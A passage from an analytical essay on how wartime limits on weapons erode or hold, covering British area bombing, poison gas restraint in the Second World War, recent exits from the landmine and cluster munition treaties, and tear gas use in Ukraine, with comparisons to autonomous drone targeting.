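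Britain's air force had planned to attack precise targets in daylight. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), reports that in 1938 the air force expected an average bombing error of no more than 300 yards by day, even from high altitude. It did not believe that bombers could achieve much against precise targets at night.

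To get through German defences in daylight, bombers had to fly faster than the fighters, bring fighter escorts, or stay in tight formation and defend themselves with their guns. Britain had neither a fast enough bomber nor a long-range escort fighter, so it relied on formations. On 4 September 1939, 29 bombers set out to attack German warships. Seven failed to return, and ten found no target. On 18 December, 24 Wellington bombers set out for Wilhelmshaven and 22 reached the area. German radar detected them 70 miles away, and controllers guided fighters to them. Bomber Command Museum's *Significant Operations* gives the losses as 12 aircraft and 57 airmen.

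A force that lost 12 of every 22 bombers it sent would have fewer than a tenth of them left after three raids. Bomber Command, the part of the air force that carried out these attacks, moved most of its operations to the night. Rickard (2007), in *Battle of Heligoland Bight, 18 December 1939*, calls this a direct result of the December losses. A senior officer, Air Commodore Coningham, had already foreseen an endless struggle against "the law that we cannot see in the dark".

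Policy on targets changed more slowly than tactics. In May 1940, as Germany overran the Low Countries and after it bombed Rotterdam, the British Cabinet allowed attacks on targets that were not strictly military. Sallagar calls this the last clear line that Britain crossed. The new targets were supposed to be as closely related as possible to military establishments. On 4 June the Air Ministry warned Sir Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, that night bombing must not degenerate into "mere indiscriminate action".

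Six weeks later, Portal explained why his crews could not do what the ministry wanted. Average crews could find only three of the ministry's ten main aircraft industry targets with any certainty, even by moonlight. Most of the targets stood alone in thinly populated country, so the many bombs that missed would hit nothing of value. Crews who cannot aim accurately do more damage if they aim at cities, where a miss still hits something. The Air Staff, which directed bombing policy, rejected this reasoning in 1940, but the reasoning eventually prevailed.

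German bombs fell on central London on the night of 24 August 1940, apparently by accident. British bombers attacked Berlin the next night, and on 7 September Germany began its sustained bombing of London. The mistake, the kind of false signal that Morrow calls noise, seems to have set off a cycle of retaliation, but Sallagar thinks the escalation would have happened anyway. In his view, the Berlin raids gave Hitler an excuse, and he acted because his threat to invade had failed. In September the Germans also shifted their main attack to night, after British fighters had inflicted heavy losses by day.

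### The Butt Report and the area-bombing directive

For the first two years of the war, Bomber Command judged its raids largely by what crews said on their return. By 1941 some bombers carried a camera that took a picture when the bombs fell. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, to compare 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims. In his report of 18 August 1941, Bensusan-Butt counted an aircraft as successful if it came within 5 miles (8 kilometres) of its target.

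| Aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked | Share within 5 miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| All of Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Under a full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Under a new moon | 1 in 15 |

The test was generous, because a circle with a 5-mile radius covers about 200 square kilometres, enough to hold a whole city. The figures also leave out crews who never claimed to have reached the target, so the share of all aircraft sent was lower. The difference between full and new moon shows how much accuracy depended on light, but moonlight also helped German night fighters find the bombers. The Ruhr had both heavy defences and industrial haze, so the figures can't separate the effect of the guns from that of poor visibility.

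Other evidence supports Butt's findings. Webster and Frankland describe a night in October 1941 when Bomber Command's targets were Karlsruhe and Stuttgart, but its aircraft were reported over 27 other places. Post-war studies found that 49 per cent of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had fallen in open country.

The report shook Churchill's confidence in bombing. In September 1941 he told Portal, by then head of the air force, that bombing would be at most a "seriously increasing annoyance" to Germany. Portal replied that victory by bombing had been the basis of British strategy since the fall of France, so if Churchill had lost faith in it, Britain would need a new strategy. Churchill kept the existing one. Britain had no other weapon that could strike Germany directly, and had already planned its production around bombers. Restricting them to the few targets they could hit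 would have meant giving up most of the campaign.

Losses at night were also rising. On 7 November 1941, 21 of the 169 aircraft sent to Berlin failed to return, and the Air Staff then told Bomber Command to save its strength for the spring. On 14 February 1942 a new directive made the morale of civilians, particularly industrial workers, the main object of the bombing. Portal specified the next day that crews should aim at built-up areas, not at dockyards or aircraft factories. Sallagar argues that the directive ratified what crews were already doing after a series of practical answers to the problems of night bombing, each so small that no one had to explicitly decide to cross a line.

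The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, part of the official history of Canada's air force, describes the first results. On 28 March 1942, 234 aircraft attacked Lübeck, an old port with narrow streets and timbered houses. They destroyed 1,425 buildings and badly damaged another 1,976, over 90 per cent of them residential. The raid killed 312 people and left 15,000 homeless, and the attackers lost 12 bombers, or 5 per cent. In April, four raids on Rostock destroyed 70 per cent of the old town, but the aircraft works there was back to full production within three days.

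Cherwell argued that destroying workers' houses was worthwhile even if the factories survived. Studies of German raids on Britain did little to support this. Raids on Hull and Birmingham had reduced production by no more than 5 per cent, and morale in Bristol had recovered quickly. But precision bombing in daylight still led to heavy losses. On 17 April 1942, 12 Lancaster bombers attacked a factory in Augsburg in daylight and seven did not come back.

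### How far the comparison with drones holds

| | Submarines | British bombers | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit required | Warn the ship and put its crew in safety | Attack an identified target | A person marks each target |
| What made this costly | Armed ships, decoys, radio reports, aircraft | Fighters and anti-aircraft guns | Jamming before lock-on |
| What the force could do instead | Torpedo ships without warning | Bomb cities at night | Let software choose |
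| Who could see a breach | Survivors and neutral governments | Everyone in the city | Often nobody |

In each case, the defence does most harm to a force that keeps the limit, so keeping it causes greater losses as the war intensifies. Armed forces also tend to respond with a change of tactics that looks minor and technical. In December 1939 Britain decided only to fly its bombers at night, but this made the later decision to bomb civilians much easier. A drone force that fits cameras and computers for navigation is in a similar position, since the same equipment can search for targets.

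The most important difference is in the last row of the table. American pressure restored the submarine rule in 1916 because the deaths of passengers were public, whereas the use of a search mode would rarely become public in that way. Submarine warfare was also partly hidden. Early in the Second World War, Germany wanted to leave its enemies uncertain about which weapon was sinking their ships, according to a defence speech in Harvard Law School's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), and a torpedoed ship could look like one that had hit a mine. That secrecy was hard to maintain as survivors multiplied. Visibility also helped to spread the bombing of cities in 1940, so breaches that nobody sees might not provoke that kind of retaliation, but might not attract outside pressure to keep the limit either.

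The cases also differ in who put up the defences. British merchant ships carried the guns and sent the radio reports themselves, which is why the Nuremberg judges excused attacks on them. Soldiers do the jamming, not the drivers and families near a road that a drone searches. A government that let software choose targets there could argue that jamming had left it no other way to attack, but the judges rejected much the same argument from Dönitz about rescuing survivors.

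Enemy defences alone did not decide whether a force kept to the rules either. The United States broke the submarine rule against an enemy with weak defences because it had planned a war on trade. Over Germany, however, its bomber force kept to daylight attacks on precise targets from 1942, as its doctrine prescribed, although it faced the same fighters that had forced the British to bomb at night. On 14 October 1943 it lost 60 of 291 bombers in one raid on Schweinfurt, and then largely stopped flying deep into Germany until long-range escort fighters arrived. American crews did not always follow the doctrine. They often bombed through cloud, and in March 1945 they burned much of Tokyo at night. But for more than a year the force over Germany accepted heavy losses to follow its doctrine because it believed that its method would win the war.

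Technology later made the rules easier to obey. Gee, a radio navigation aid introduced in 1942, roughly doubled the number of British aircraft reaching the target area, though it could place them only within a diamond three to four miles long. By August 1944 Allied fighters controlled the air over much of western Europe, and British daylight bombing in good weather could be extremely accurate, according to the Government of Canada's official history. Some officers pressed Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command from 1942, to make more of his attacks in daylight. He did so in part, but his force, which had spent three years building its aircraft, training and tactics around bombing city areas, continued to bomb them until the spring of 1945.

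## Poison gas: used in the First World War, mostly withheld in the Second

In the First World War, armies abandoned a treaty limit on poison gas within nine months and kept using gas until the end. In the Second, the main European powers had large stocks of gas and no means of inspecting one another's. Many of them had joined a treaty against using gas on condition that they could retaliate. These powers still did not use gas against each other on the battlefield, even while they burned cities and sank merchant ships without warning. There is no better precedent for a rule without inspections lasting through a large war.

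### The 1899 declaration and the cylinders at Ypres

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The promise, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, bound only the states that joined it, and only until a state outside it entered the war. *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons* notes that the United States never ratified it. On a plain reading, the declaration therefore stopped being binding when America entered the war in April 1917, but by then both sides had been using gas for two years.

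The German army began with chemical shells, which it fired in France in October 1914 and at the Russians in January 1915, without useful effect either time, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*. It then tried steel cylinders. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened almost 6,000 of them along a 7-kilometre front and let the wind carry 150 to 168 tonnes of chlorine towards the French lines, according to figures in Arms Control Law's *First modern chemical warfare* (2013). More than 1,000 French soldiers died and the rest fled, but the Germans had not expected such a success and had too few troops ready to exploit it.

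Germany had released the gas from cylinders rather than projectiles, so it could argue that it had kept to the letter of the declaration. In the House of Commons that May, a member asked whether any convention forbade gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, conceded that the declaration covered only projectiles, but said its object was obviously to stop the gas, not the means of spreading it (Hansard, 1915). Separate Hague rules banned poison outright. Germany's official defence in June was that France had used gas first (*German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas*, 1915). French troops had used tear gas, and the line between irritants and poisons has caused problems again in Ukraine.

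The wording probably didn't cause the attack. *The Second Battle of Ypres*, an enthusiast's account on Military History Online, says that Germany chose cylinders because it was short of shells, and that some commanders feared for the country's reputation and expected the Allies to copy them. Legro reports that sceptical officers agreed to try gas because its advocates promised to break the stalemate in the trenches. The narrow definition did make the decision easier to defend, and the American phrase "specific target group" could help a government in the same way.

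Britain retaliated quickly. On 4 May, twelve days after the attack, another member asked whether Britain would let Germany go on using gas without replying in kind, according to Hansard's *Asphyxiating Gases (Use by Germans)*. He also pointed out that the army's official reporter had described the German cylinders on 6 April, more than two weeks before the attack. The cabinet soon approved a British gas programme, and British troops released chlorine at Loos on 25 September. The wind in Flanders blows mostly from the west, towards what were then the German lines, so Germany had started a kind of warfare in which the wind favoured its enemies. Both sides moved on to phosgene and then to mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. By 1916 they were firing gas shells at each other, which the declaration forbade even on its narrowest reading.

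### A ban on use instead of possession

After the war, governments struggled to find a part of gas warfare that they could control. In 1920 a commission of officers advising the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, concluded that limits on making gas in peacetime would not restrict its use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) explains that many of the chemicals had ordinary commercial uses, so it was hard to tell a factory's purpose from its output. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's founders, suggested asking scientists to publish all their research on war gases so that no country would have an advantage. The Washington treaty of 1922 included a ban on gas, but the ban never took effect because France rejected the treaty over its submarine rules.

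In 1925 the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas at a Geneva conference on the arms trade. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would have no way to respond to those that had one. The Italian delegate, General de Marinis, argued that a promise not to use gas mattered far more than a ban on selling it. On 17 June the delegates signed a separate one-page protocol banning the use of gas and "bacteriological methods of warfare" in war.

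The Geneva Protocol still allowed states to develop, make and store gas. The parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract. A party could retaliate in kind if its enemy broke the promise, and it owed nothing to colonies, rebel groups or states outside the Protocol. Many governments spelled this out in reservations when they joined. NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, says the treaty had no verification mechanism and amounted to an agreement not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed the Protocol but did not ratify it before the Second World War.

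Banning only the use of gas required much less inspection than a ban on stocks would have. Each government could assume that its rivals had gas, so it needed to know only whether they had used it.

### Britain's plan to use gas first

Britain and Germany exchanged promises in 1939 not to use gas first. On 15 June 1940, when Britain expected German troops to land on its beaches, the head of the British army, General Sir John Dill, proposed breaking the promise. He wanted aircraft to spray gas on the landings even if Germany had not used any, because soldiers crowded on a beach would make "a splendid target". He argued that a country fighting for its existence should use whatever offered the best chance of success. The Scottish newspaper The Herald, citing declassified files in the British archives, reports that the Director of Home Defence objected. He wrote that Britain would lose the moral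 advantage of keeping its pledges in return for a minor tactical surprise, and would suffer badly from retaliation. One of Dill's own generals said that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won".

Churchill took Dill's side. On 30 June he wrote that there was no need to wait for the enemy to use gas, and he ordered more production. The air force assigned twelve squadrons to the task, and by May 1941 the plans extended to neutral Ireland. The public learned of them only many years after the war, according to The Independent's *Churchill’s secret chemical war*.

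Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, and the limit lasted through the summer of 1940 at least partly because Germany never did. Nobody knows whether Churchill would have given the order. Ukrainian officials who defend battlefield AI as a matter of survival are making Dill's argument, which persuaded Churchill in 1940 even though Britain had accepted the Protocol.

### Why nobody started a gas war in Europe

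Fear of retaliation is the best-documented explanation for why gas was mostly withheld in the Second World War. In May 1942 Churchill publicly threatened to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. In a memo dated 6 July 1944, which The Herald prints in full, he told his chief military adviser that the Normandy beaches had been the greatest temptation Germany ever faced to use gas, and that only fear of retaliation had held it back. He estimated that Britain could drop 20 tons of gas for every German ton.

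The same fear restrained the Americans in the Pacific. After heavy losses at Tarawa in late 1943, the head of the US Army's chemical service asked to use gas on the Japanese. Army planners refused because Germany might take it as an excuse to gas the coming landings in France, according to American Heritage's *Why We Didn’t Use Poison Gas in World War II* (1985). An army expert later estimated that German gas could have delayed those landings by six months.

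Deterrence is a much weaker explanation for the summer of 1945. Germany had surrendered, and Japan had made only about 7,500 tons of gas, compared with 135,000 in the United States, and lacked the air power to use it far from home. The US Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, wanted to use gas against troops dug into caves, but the United States held back. The chapter by Price and Tannenwald in Katzenstein cites this restraint as evidence that deterrence alone cannot explain why states withheld gas. But the period was a short test, since only three months separated the German surrender from the Japanese one, and the invasion in which gas would have been most useful was not due until November. Marshall also apparently never took the proposal to President Truman.

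Germany may have feared Allied nerve agents, though the Allies had none. German chemists had developed Tabun, a nerve agent, which kills by disrupting the signals between nerves and muscles. Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, told an American court at Nuremberg about a conference on 15 May 1943 at which Hitler asked what the other side was doing. Hitler believed that Germany had a monopoly on Tabun. Ambros replied that scientists had published work on it as early as 1902, and that other countries could soon make such gases in much larger quantities. Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII* reproduces the testimony.

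Ambros had a strong motive to tell this story because he was on trial, and the court convicted him over slave labour at the company's Auschwitz plant. But parts of it are plausible. He said that Goebbels, Bormann and the labour chief Robert Ley wanted gas warfare but Hitler himself did not seem to, and that the question came up again in August 1944 with the same result. If he told the truth, secrecy about stocks strengthened the limit, because Hitler had to allow for the possibility that the enemy had large ones. Secrecy about autonomous drones is likely to weaken limits, because a government that suspects its enemy of letting software choose targets has a reason to do the same.

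Ambros also testified that for most types of gas Germany had met less than half of what its general staff required. Hermann Göring, who commanded the air force, gave another reason. The army relied on horses to move supplies and had no gas masks that would fit them, according to the University of Texas' *The Military Conflict*. Shortages like these can explain a delay, but they are a less convincing explanation for withholding gas through six years in which Germany made about 70,000 tons of it.

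Gas was also poorly suited to fast-moving armies. German commanders planned to break through with tanks and encircle the enemy, and gas would have filled their supply columns with extra equipment and slowed troops crossing contaminated ground. Admiral Ernest King of the US Navy thought no gas matched high explosive pound for pound. When Churchill asked in 1944 for a "cold-blooded calculation" of what gas could do, his military advisers answered that it would divert bombers from better targets and would not decide the war. Limited usefulness is a good explanation for Germany's restraint during its offensives of 1939 to 1942 but a poor one for the later years, when Germany was mostly defending and could have used gas to close a beach or a river crossing.

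### The incidents that armies chose to overlook

Legro's evidence that militaries disliked gas consists largely of accidents and suspicious incidents that could have started a gas war. In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several Germans. The German command correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941 German units made five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard burns. Their superiors decided that the Soviets had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, and did not pursue the matter.

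The Allies behaved similarly. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs, which the Allies had brought only for retaliation. About 1,000 civilians and soldiers died. The Allies censored the medical reports, and when the secret began to leak they prepared a statement repeating that they would not use gas first. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

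Legro contrasts these cases with Britain's response to the stray raid on London in 1940. He argues that Britain's air force believed in bombing cities, while neither country's army wanted gas. British officers saw gas as a complication and resented the chemists and special companies that had come with it in the First World War.

Dill's proposal fits this argument poorly, because he headed the army that supposedly disliked the weapon. Fear of retaliation would also make a general interpret an ambiguous incident charitably, so its effect is hard to separate from that of culture. The clearest evidence for culture comes from the Far East. In 1942 British officers ignored good evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because they feared Japanese gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was safe, but the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

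Stigma was strongest at the top of the American government. Roosevelt had never secured ratification of the Protocol, but in June 1943 he promised that the United States would "under no circumstances" use gas first, which discouraged planners from preparing proposals he would reject. His chief of staff, Admiral Leahy, opposed gas on explicitly moral grounds. About 75 per cent of Americans opposed using it first at the time of Tarawa, but by mid-1945, after the losses on Iwo Jima, support for first use was close to 40 per cent. In a 1944 survey of American soldiers in Hawaii, analysed in *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, 24 per cent favoured using gas first against Japan and 67 per cent favoured it only in retaliation. The majority view was roughly the position the Protocol allowed.

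Churchill had no such objection. He compared changing attitudes to gas with the rise and fall of women's hemlines, and complained that he gave way only because he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The military's opposition probably mattered more than the clergy's. Fear of retaliation and doubts about the weapon's value explain most of the restraint in Europe. Dislike and stigma help explain why neither side used an accident as an excuse to start using gas.

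### Enemies who could not reply

Italy had joined the Protocol, and its delegate had argued in 1925 for putting the promise not to use gas first. In 1935 and 1936 its air force used mustard gas on Ethiopia, which had no gas and no way to deliver any to Italy. Japan used gas repeatedly in China, whose army could not retaliate in kind either. Italy and Japan later fought Britain and the United States, which could retaliate in kind, and neither Italy nor Japan used gas against them on any scale. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, presumes that the Axis states held back because they knew the Allies had gas.

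Outside threats did not protect the Chinese. In June 1942 Roosevelt warned that America would treat gas attacks on China as attacks on itself and retaliate "in full measure". Reports of Japanese gas kept arriving, but he did not retaliate. American Heritage accepts his advisers' view that local commanders were responsible, but historians have since published Japanese records that include earlier authorisations from army headquarters in Tokyo. The Allies knew of the breach and had the means to carry out the threat, but preferred not to widen the war. Villagers beside a Ukrainian or Russian supply road would depend on the same kind of outside threat for protection if software chose the targets there.

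Nazi Germany murdered more than two million prisoners, most of them Jews, with carbon monoxide and the pesticide Zyklon B. This was genocide against captives, not gas warfare, so it does not count as a battlefield breach. But it shows that moral revulsion at gas did not restrain Germany's leaders, which is a reason to look for military explanations of why their army mostly withheld gas in battle. Campaigners asked Roosevelt to threaten Germany with gas unless the killing stopped, and the American military chiefs replied that the question was outside their responsibility.

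### What an enemy can see

The Protocol was partly verifiable. No government could count its enemy's gas bombs, but a gas attack was hard to hide or fake. In 1945 American army staff considered ways to reverse Roosevelt's pledge, including staging a Japanese gas attack and claiming to retaliate. A secret army report advised that the deception was unlikely to last long.

Small gas attacks were harder to confirm than large ones. When Churchill promised Stalin retaliation for any German gas attack on Soviet troops, his chiefs of staff protested that Britain could not check a Soviet claim. Armies could risk overlooking a doubtful case because they would certainly have recognised a large attack. With drones that choose their own targets, an army that dismissed the first suspicious strike could not count on noticing when such strikes became routine.

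| Weapon | Can an enemy tell that a state has it? | Can an enemy tell that a state has used it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Rarely | Usually, and almost always if the attack is large |
| Germ weapons | Rarely | Sometimes, since an outbreak may look natural |
| Terminal guidance on drones | Often, from captured modules | Sometimes |
| Software that chooses targets | Rarely | Rarely |

Germ weapons, which the Protocol also banned, are therefore a closer parallel to autonomous target selection than gas is. The Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski, who proposed banning them in 1925, warned that a state could make them "with absolute secrecy" and release them secretly too. Japan secretly spread plague and other diseases in China from 1940. China publicly accused Japan during the war, but other governments doubted the evidence, and no Allied government retaliated. The full extent of the programme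 took decades to emerge.

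## Landmines, cluster munitions and riot-control agents since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, five European states have given formal notice and left the treaty against antipersonnel landmines. Ukraine has declared the treaty suspended, which the other parties say it cannot do. Ukraine and dozens of other countries accuse Russia of using tear gas on the battlefield in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia denies this.

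The 1997 Ottawa Convention forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. Because the ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons, the convention is the closest treaty in force to a ban on letting machines select targets. Governments adopted it, however, because mines keep killing civilians for decades after a war.

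### Five states leave the landmine treaty

A state that wants to leave the Ottawa Convention must explain its reasons and wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, it must keep obeying the treaty until the war is over. This rule did not delay the five states' withdrawals, because all five were at peace.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
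| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Needs the widest choice of weapons against a Russian threat |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | No alternative can replace what mines add |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would slow an invader and wear down its troops |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Must be ready for a long, large-scale war |
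| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Keeping the ban gives an enemy an advantage |

Poland gave the bluntest explanation, warning in its notice that enemies could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint" (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). Lithuania pointed out that Ukraine's membership of the treaty had not stopped Russia from mining Ukrainian land (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). Estonia's foreign minister, quoted by the Azerbaijani news agency Trend, rejected "unilateral restrictions" that adversaries disregard.

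Russia had never joined the treaty, so these governments had accepted a one-sided restriction from the start. They kept to it for 13 to 22 years, and Latvia had destroyed its last mines by 2010. They later came to see a Russian attack as more likely. Complying had put them at almost no disadvantage while they expected peace, but the disadvantage grew once they began planning for an invasion.

None of the five notices estimates the size of that cost. Latvia claims in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that nothing can replace mines used together with other weapons, but offers no evidence. Estonia more carefully describes the military value of mines as an assumption in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025).

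The governments plan to use their new freedom to acquire mines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from Polish manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Poland's purchase would provide more than 20 mines per metre of its land border with Russia and Belarus, though Polish officials have also talked of exporting some to allies.

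The rule against leaving during a war was meant to hold states to the ban when they most wanted to break it, but it also gives states that expect a war a reason to leave before it starts. A treaty on weapon autonomy with the same rule would probably lose some of its most threatened members before any war began.

### Cluster munitions and Lithuania's earlier exit

Lithuania had already left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans shells, rockets and bombs that open in the air and scatter bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and then act like landmines. Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024 and on 6 March 2025 became the first state to leave. Its government argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not give up an effective weapon that Russia was using freely. Twelve days after Lithuania left, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic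 states jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty too. Lithuania had shown its neighbours that an ally could leave such a treaty without serious punishment, though the dates don't prove that one exit caused the other.

Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined the cluster munitions treaty, so it could not bind them. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily since the first day of the invasion, including in towns, and Ukraine used its Soviet-made stocks from early in the war. In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send Ukraine cluster artillery shells. President Biden explained that Ukraine was running out of ammunition. The United States later also supplied missiles that carry bomblets.

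The Pentagon said that no more than 2.35 per cent of the bomblets in these cluster shells failed to explode. A common type holds 72 bomblets, so even at that rate 1,000 such shells would leave about 1,700 unexploded. Mine-clearance specialists have often found higher failure rates in the field. Ukraine promised to keep the shells out of cities and to record where it fired them.

In 2008 the Pentagon decided that from the end of 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped that decision in a memorandum in November 2017, and did not have to notify other governments or give them reasons. Its 2012 clause on jammed drones is also only a policy, so the Pentagon could drop it just as easily.

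The treaty still has more than 100 parties, which met in Laos in 2026. Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, describes a busy autumn of such meetings. Yusupov (2026), in the same publication, saw new risks that year of states buying and spreading the weapons.

### Ukraine suspends a treaty it cannot leave

Ukraine could not withdraw from the landmine treaty as its neighbours did, because it was already at war. President Zelensky still signed a withdrawal decree on 29 June 2025. The government then changed course, and 299 members of parliament voted to suspend the treaty until Russia's aggression ends (Bereziuk, *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*). In a one-sentence notice to the UN, Ukraine declared the treaty suspended from 17 July 2025 under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties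 (full text in United Nations, *Ukraine*, 2025).

Ukraine gave its reasons in a draft law, which Human Rights Watch (2025) analyses. The Vienna Convention lets a state withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argued that when it joined the landmine treaty, it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States undertook not to use force against it, and that it could not have foreseen Russia's invasion.

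Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign for the landmine treaty and is not neutral, but its objections are strong. The parties promised never to use mines "under any circumstances", and states that sign a weapons treaty must expect it to apply in war, even if Ukraine did not foresee this one. The withdrawal rule is even harder for Ukraine to answer. If a state at war cannot leave the treaty until the fighting ends, it makes little sense to let it drop the same obligations immediately by calling the step a suspension.

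Human Rights Watch also argues that the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances does not cover the outbreak of hostilities. This objection is weaker because it removes the legal ground that Ukraine chose but leaves open what other law might allow.

Ukraine could not use Russia's use of mines as a legal justification either. Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium*, a legal commentary, explains that Russia is not a party to the landmine ban treaty and so cannot have breached it. Governments wrote the treaty to apply whatever the enemy does, unlike the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas, which many states joined on condition that they could retaliate.

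Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Treaty, according to *States Parties Affirm*, a statement by the mine-clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid. In December 2025 the treaty's parties adopted a report affirming that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They called on Ukraine to keep working with them and imposed no penalty.

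Despite the ruling, Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new antipersonnel mines in violation of the treaty, including types that drones deliver, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Some were 3D-printed, according to The National. When reports emerged that its forces had fired mines by rocket around the occupied city of Izium in 2022, Ukraine promised to investigate. By 2025 it openly claimed a right to use mines, which suggests that the stigma attached to them had weakened, at least among Ukrainians.

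### Tear gas in the trenches

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets police use tear gas, as they do all over the world, but forbids armies to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare". Soldiers can't tell at first whether a cloud of gas is tear gas or something lethal, and an army that believes it is under chemical attack may respond with chemical weapons of its own. Tear gas also makes other weapons more deadly. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, cites Western intelligence findings that Russian forces use it to drive Ukrainian troops out of their trenches and then shoot them in the open.

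Ukraine asked the convention's inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to examine evidence from several incidents. In one of them, on 20 September 2024, soldiers near the village of Illinka heard a drone approach and, a few minutes later, something land in their trench. One went to look, saw a silver grenade and left with streaming eyes. Ukrainian investigators collected the grenade two days later. The inspectors interviewed witnesses, checked the times recorded in photographs and messages, and sent material to two laboratories working separately. Both found CS, a common tear gas, in the grenade and in the stained soil beside it, according to OPCW (2024).

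A second report, OPCW (2025), confirmed CS in every grenade that Ukraine had collected from dugouts at two more positions. The third, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), gives the best evidence of how the grenades arrived. On 28 February 2025, a Ukrainian border guard near Mariivka intercepted the video from an approaching FPV drone and recognised the power lines that cross the Dnieper between his post and the nuclear plant on the Russian-held bank. His commander shot at the drone from about 30 metres, and soldiers found two grenades in the wreckage. The report records CS in both grenades and faint traces of it on the drone's frame.

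Ukrainians collected all the samples, which weakens the evidence, though the OPCW judged that they had followed proper procedures and that nobody had tampered with the chain of custody. The inspectors did not try to establish who was responsible, and their first report did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the chemical (The Moscow Times, 2024). Ukraine had asked for technical help, and a formal investigation of alleged use requires a separate "specific substantiated request" from a member state, as Arms Control Today's *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations* explains. Russia is by far the most likely source, since the grenades fell in trenches occupied by Ukrainian soldiers, who saw the Mariivka drone coming towards them over the river.

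Russia calls the accusations "absolutely groundless and unsubstantiated". Its ambassador told the OPCW's annual conference in November 2026 that Ukraine, not Russia, was using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, according to *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* by the Russian state agency TASS. The OPCW has published no finding that supports this charge against Ukraine. Britain and the United States accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, but the three OPCW reports found only tear gas.

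By November 2026 Ukraine claimed to have documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian munitions filled with riot-control agents or other toxic chemicals since 2022, or roughly 250 a month. The inspectors' three reports cover a handful of these, and the quickest came out 59 days after the attack it investigated. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. Those countries make up fewer than one in five of the OPCW's 193 members. The officials also wanted the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, but it had not done so two years after the first laboratory results.

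Inspections have done more to stop states from possessing chemical weapons than from using them. OPCW inspectors watched Russia and the United States destroy the huge chemical arsenals they had declared, and no one has credibly reported mass attacks with nerve or mustard gas in this war. Inspectors did not stop small secret programmes. Britain holds Russia responsible for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, a charge it repeated in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Nor can inspectors take away tear gas grenades that a government may lawfully keep for its police. Using those grenades in a trench is illegal, but inspectors can only detect the violation after it happens, and the soldiers have left the trench by the time laboratories confirm it.

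### Most parties stayed

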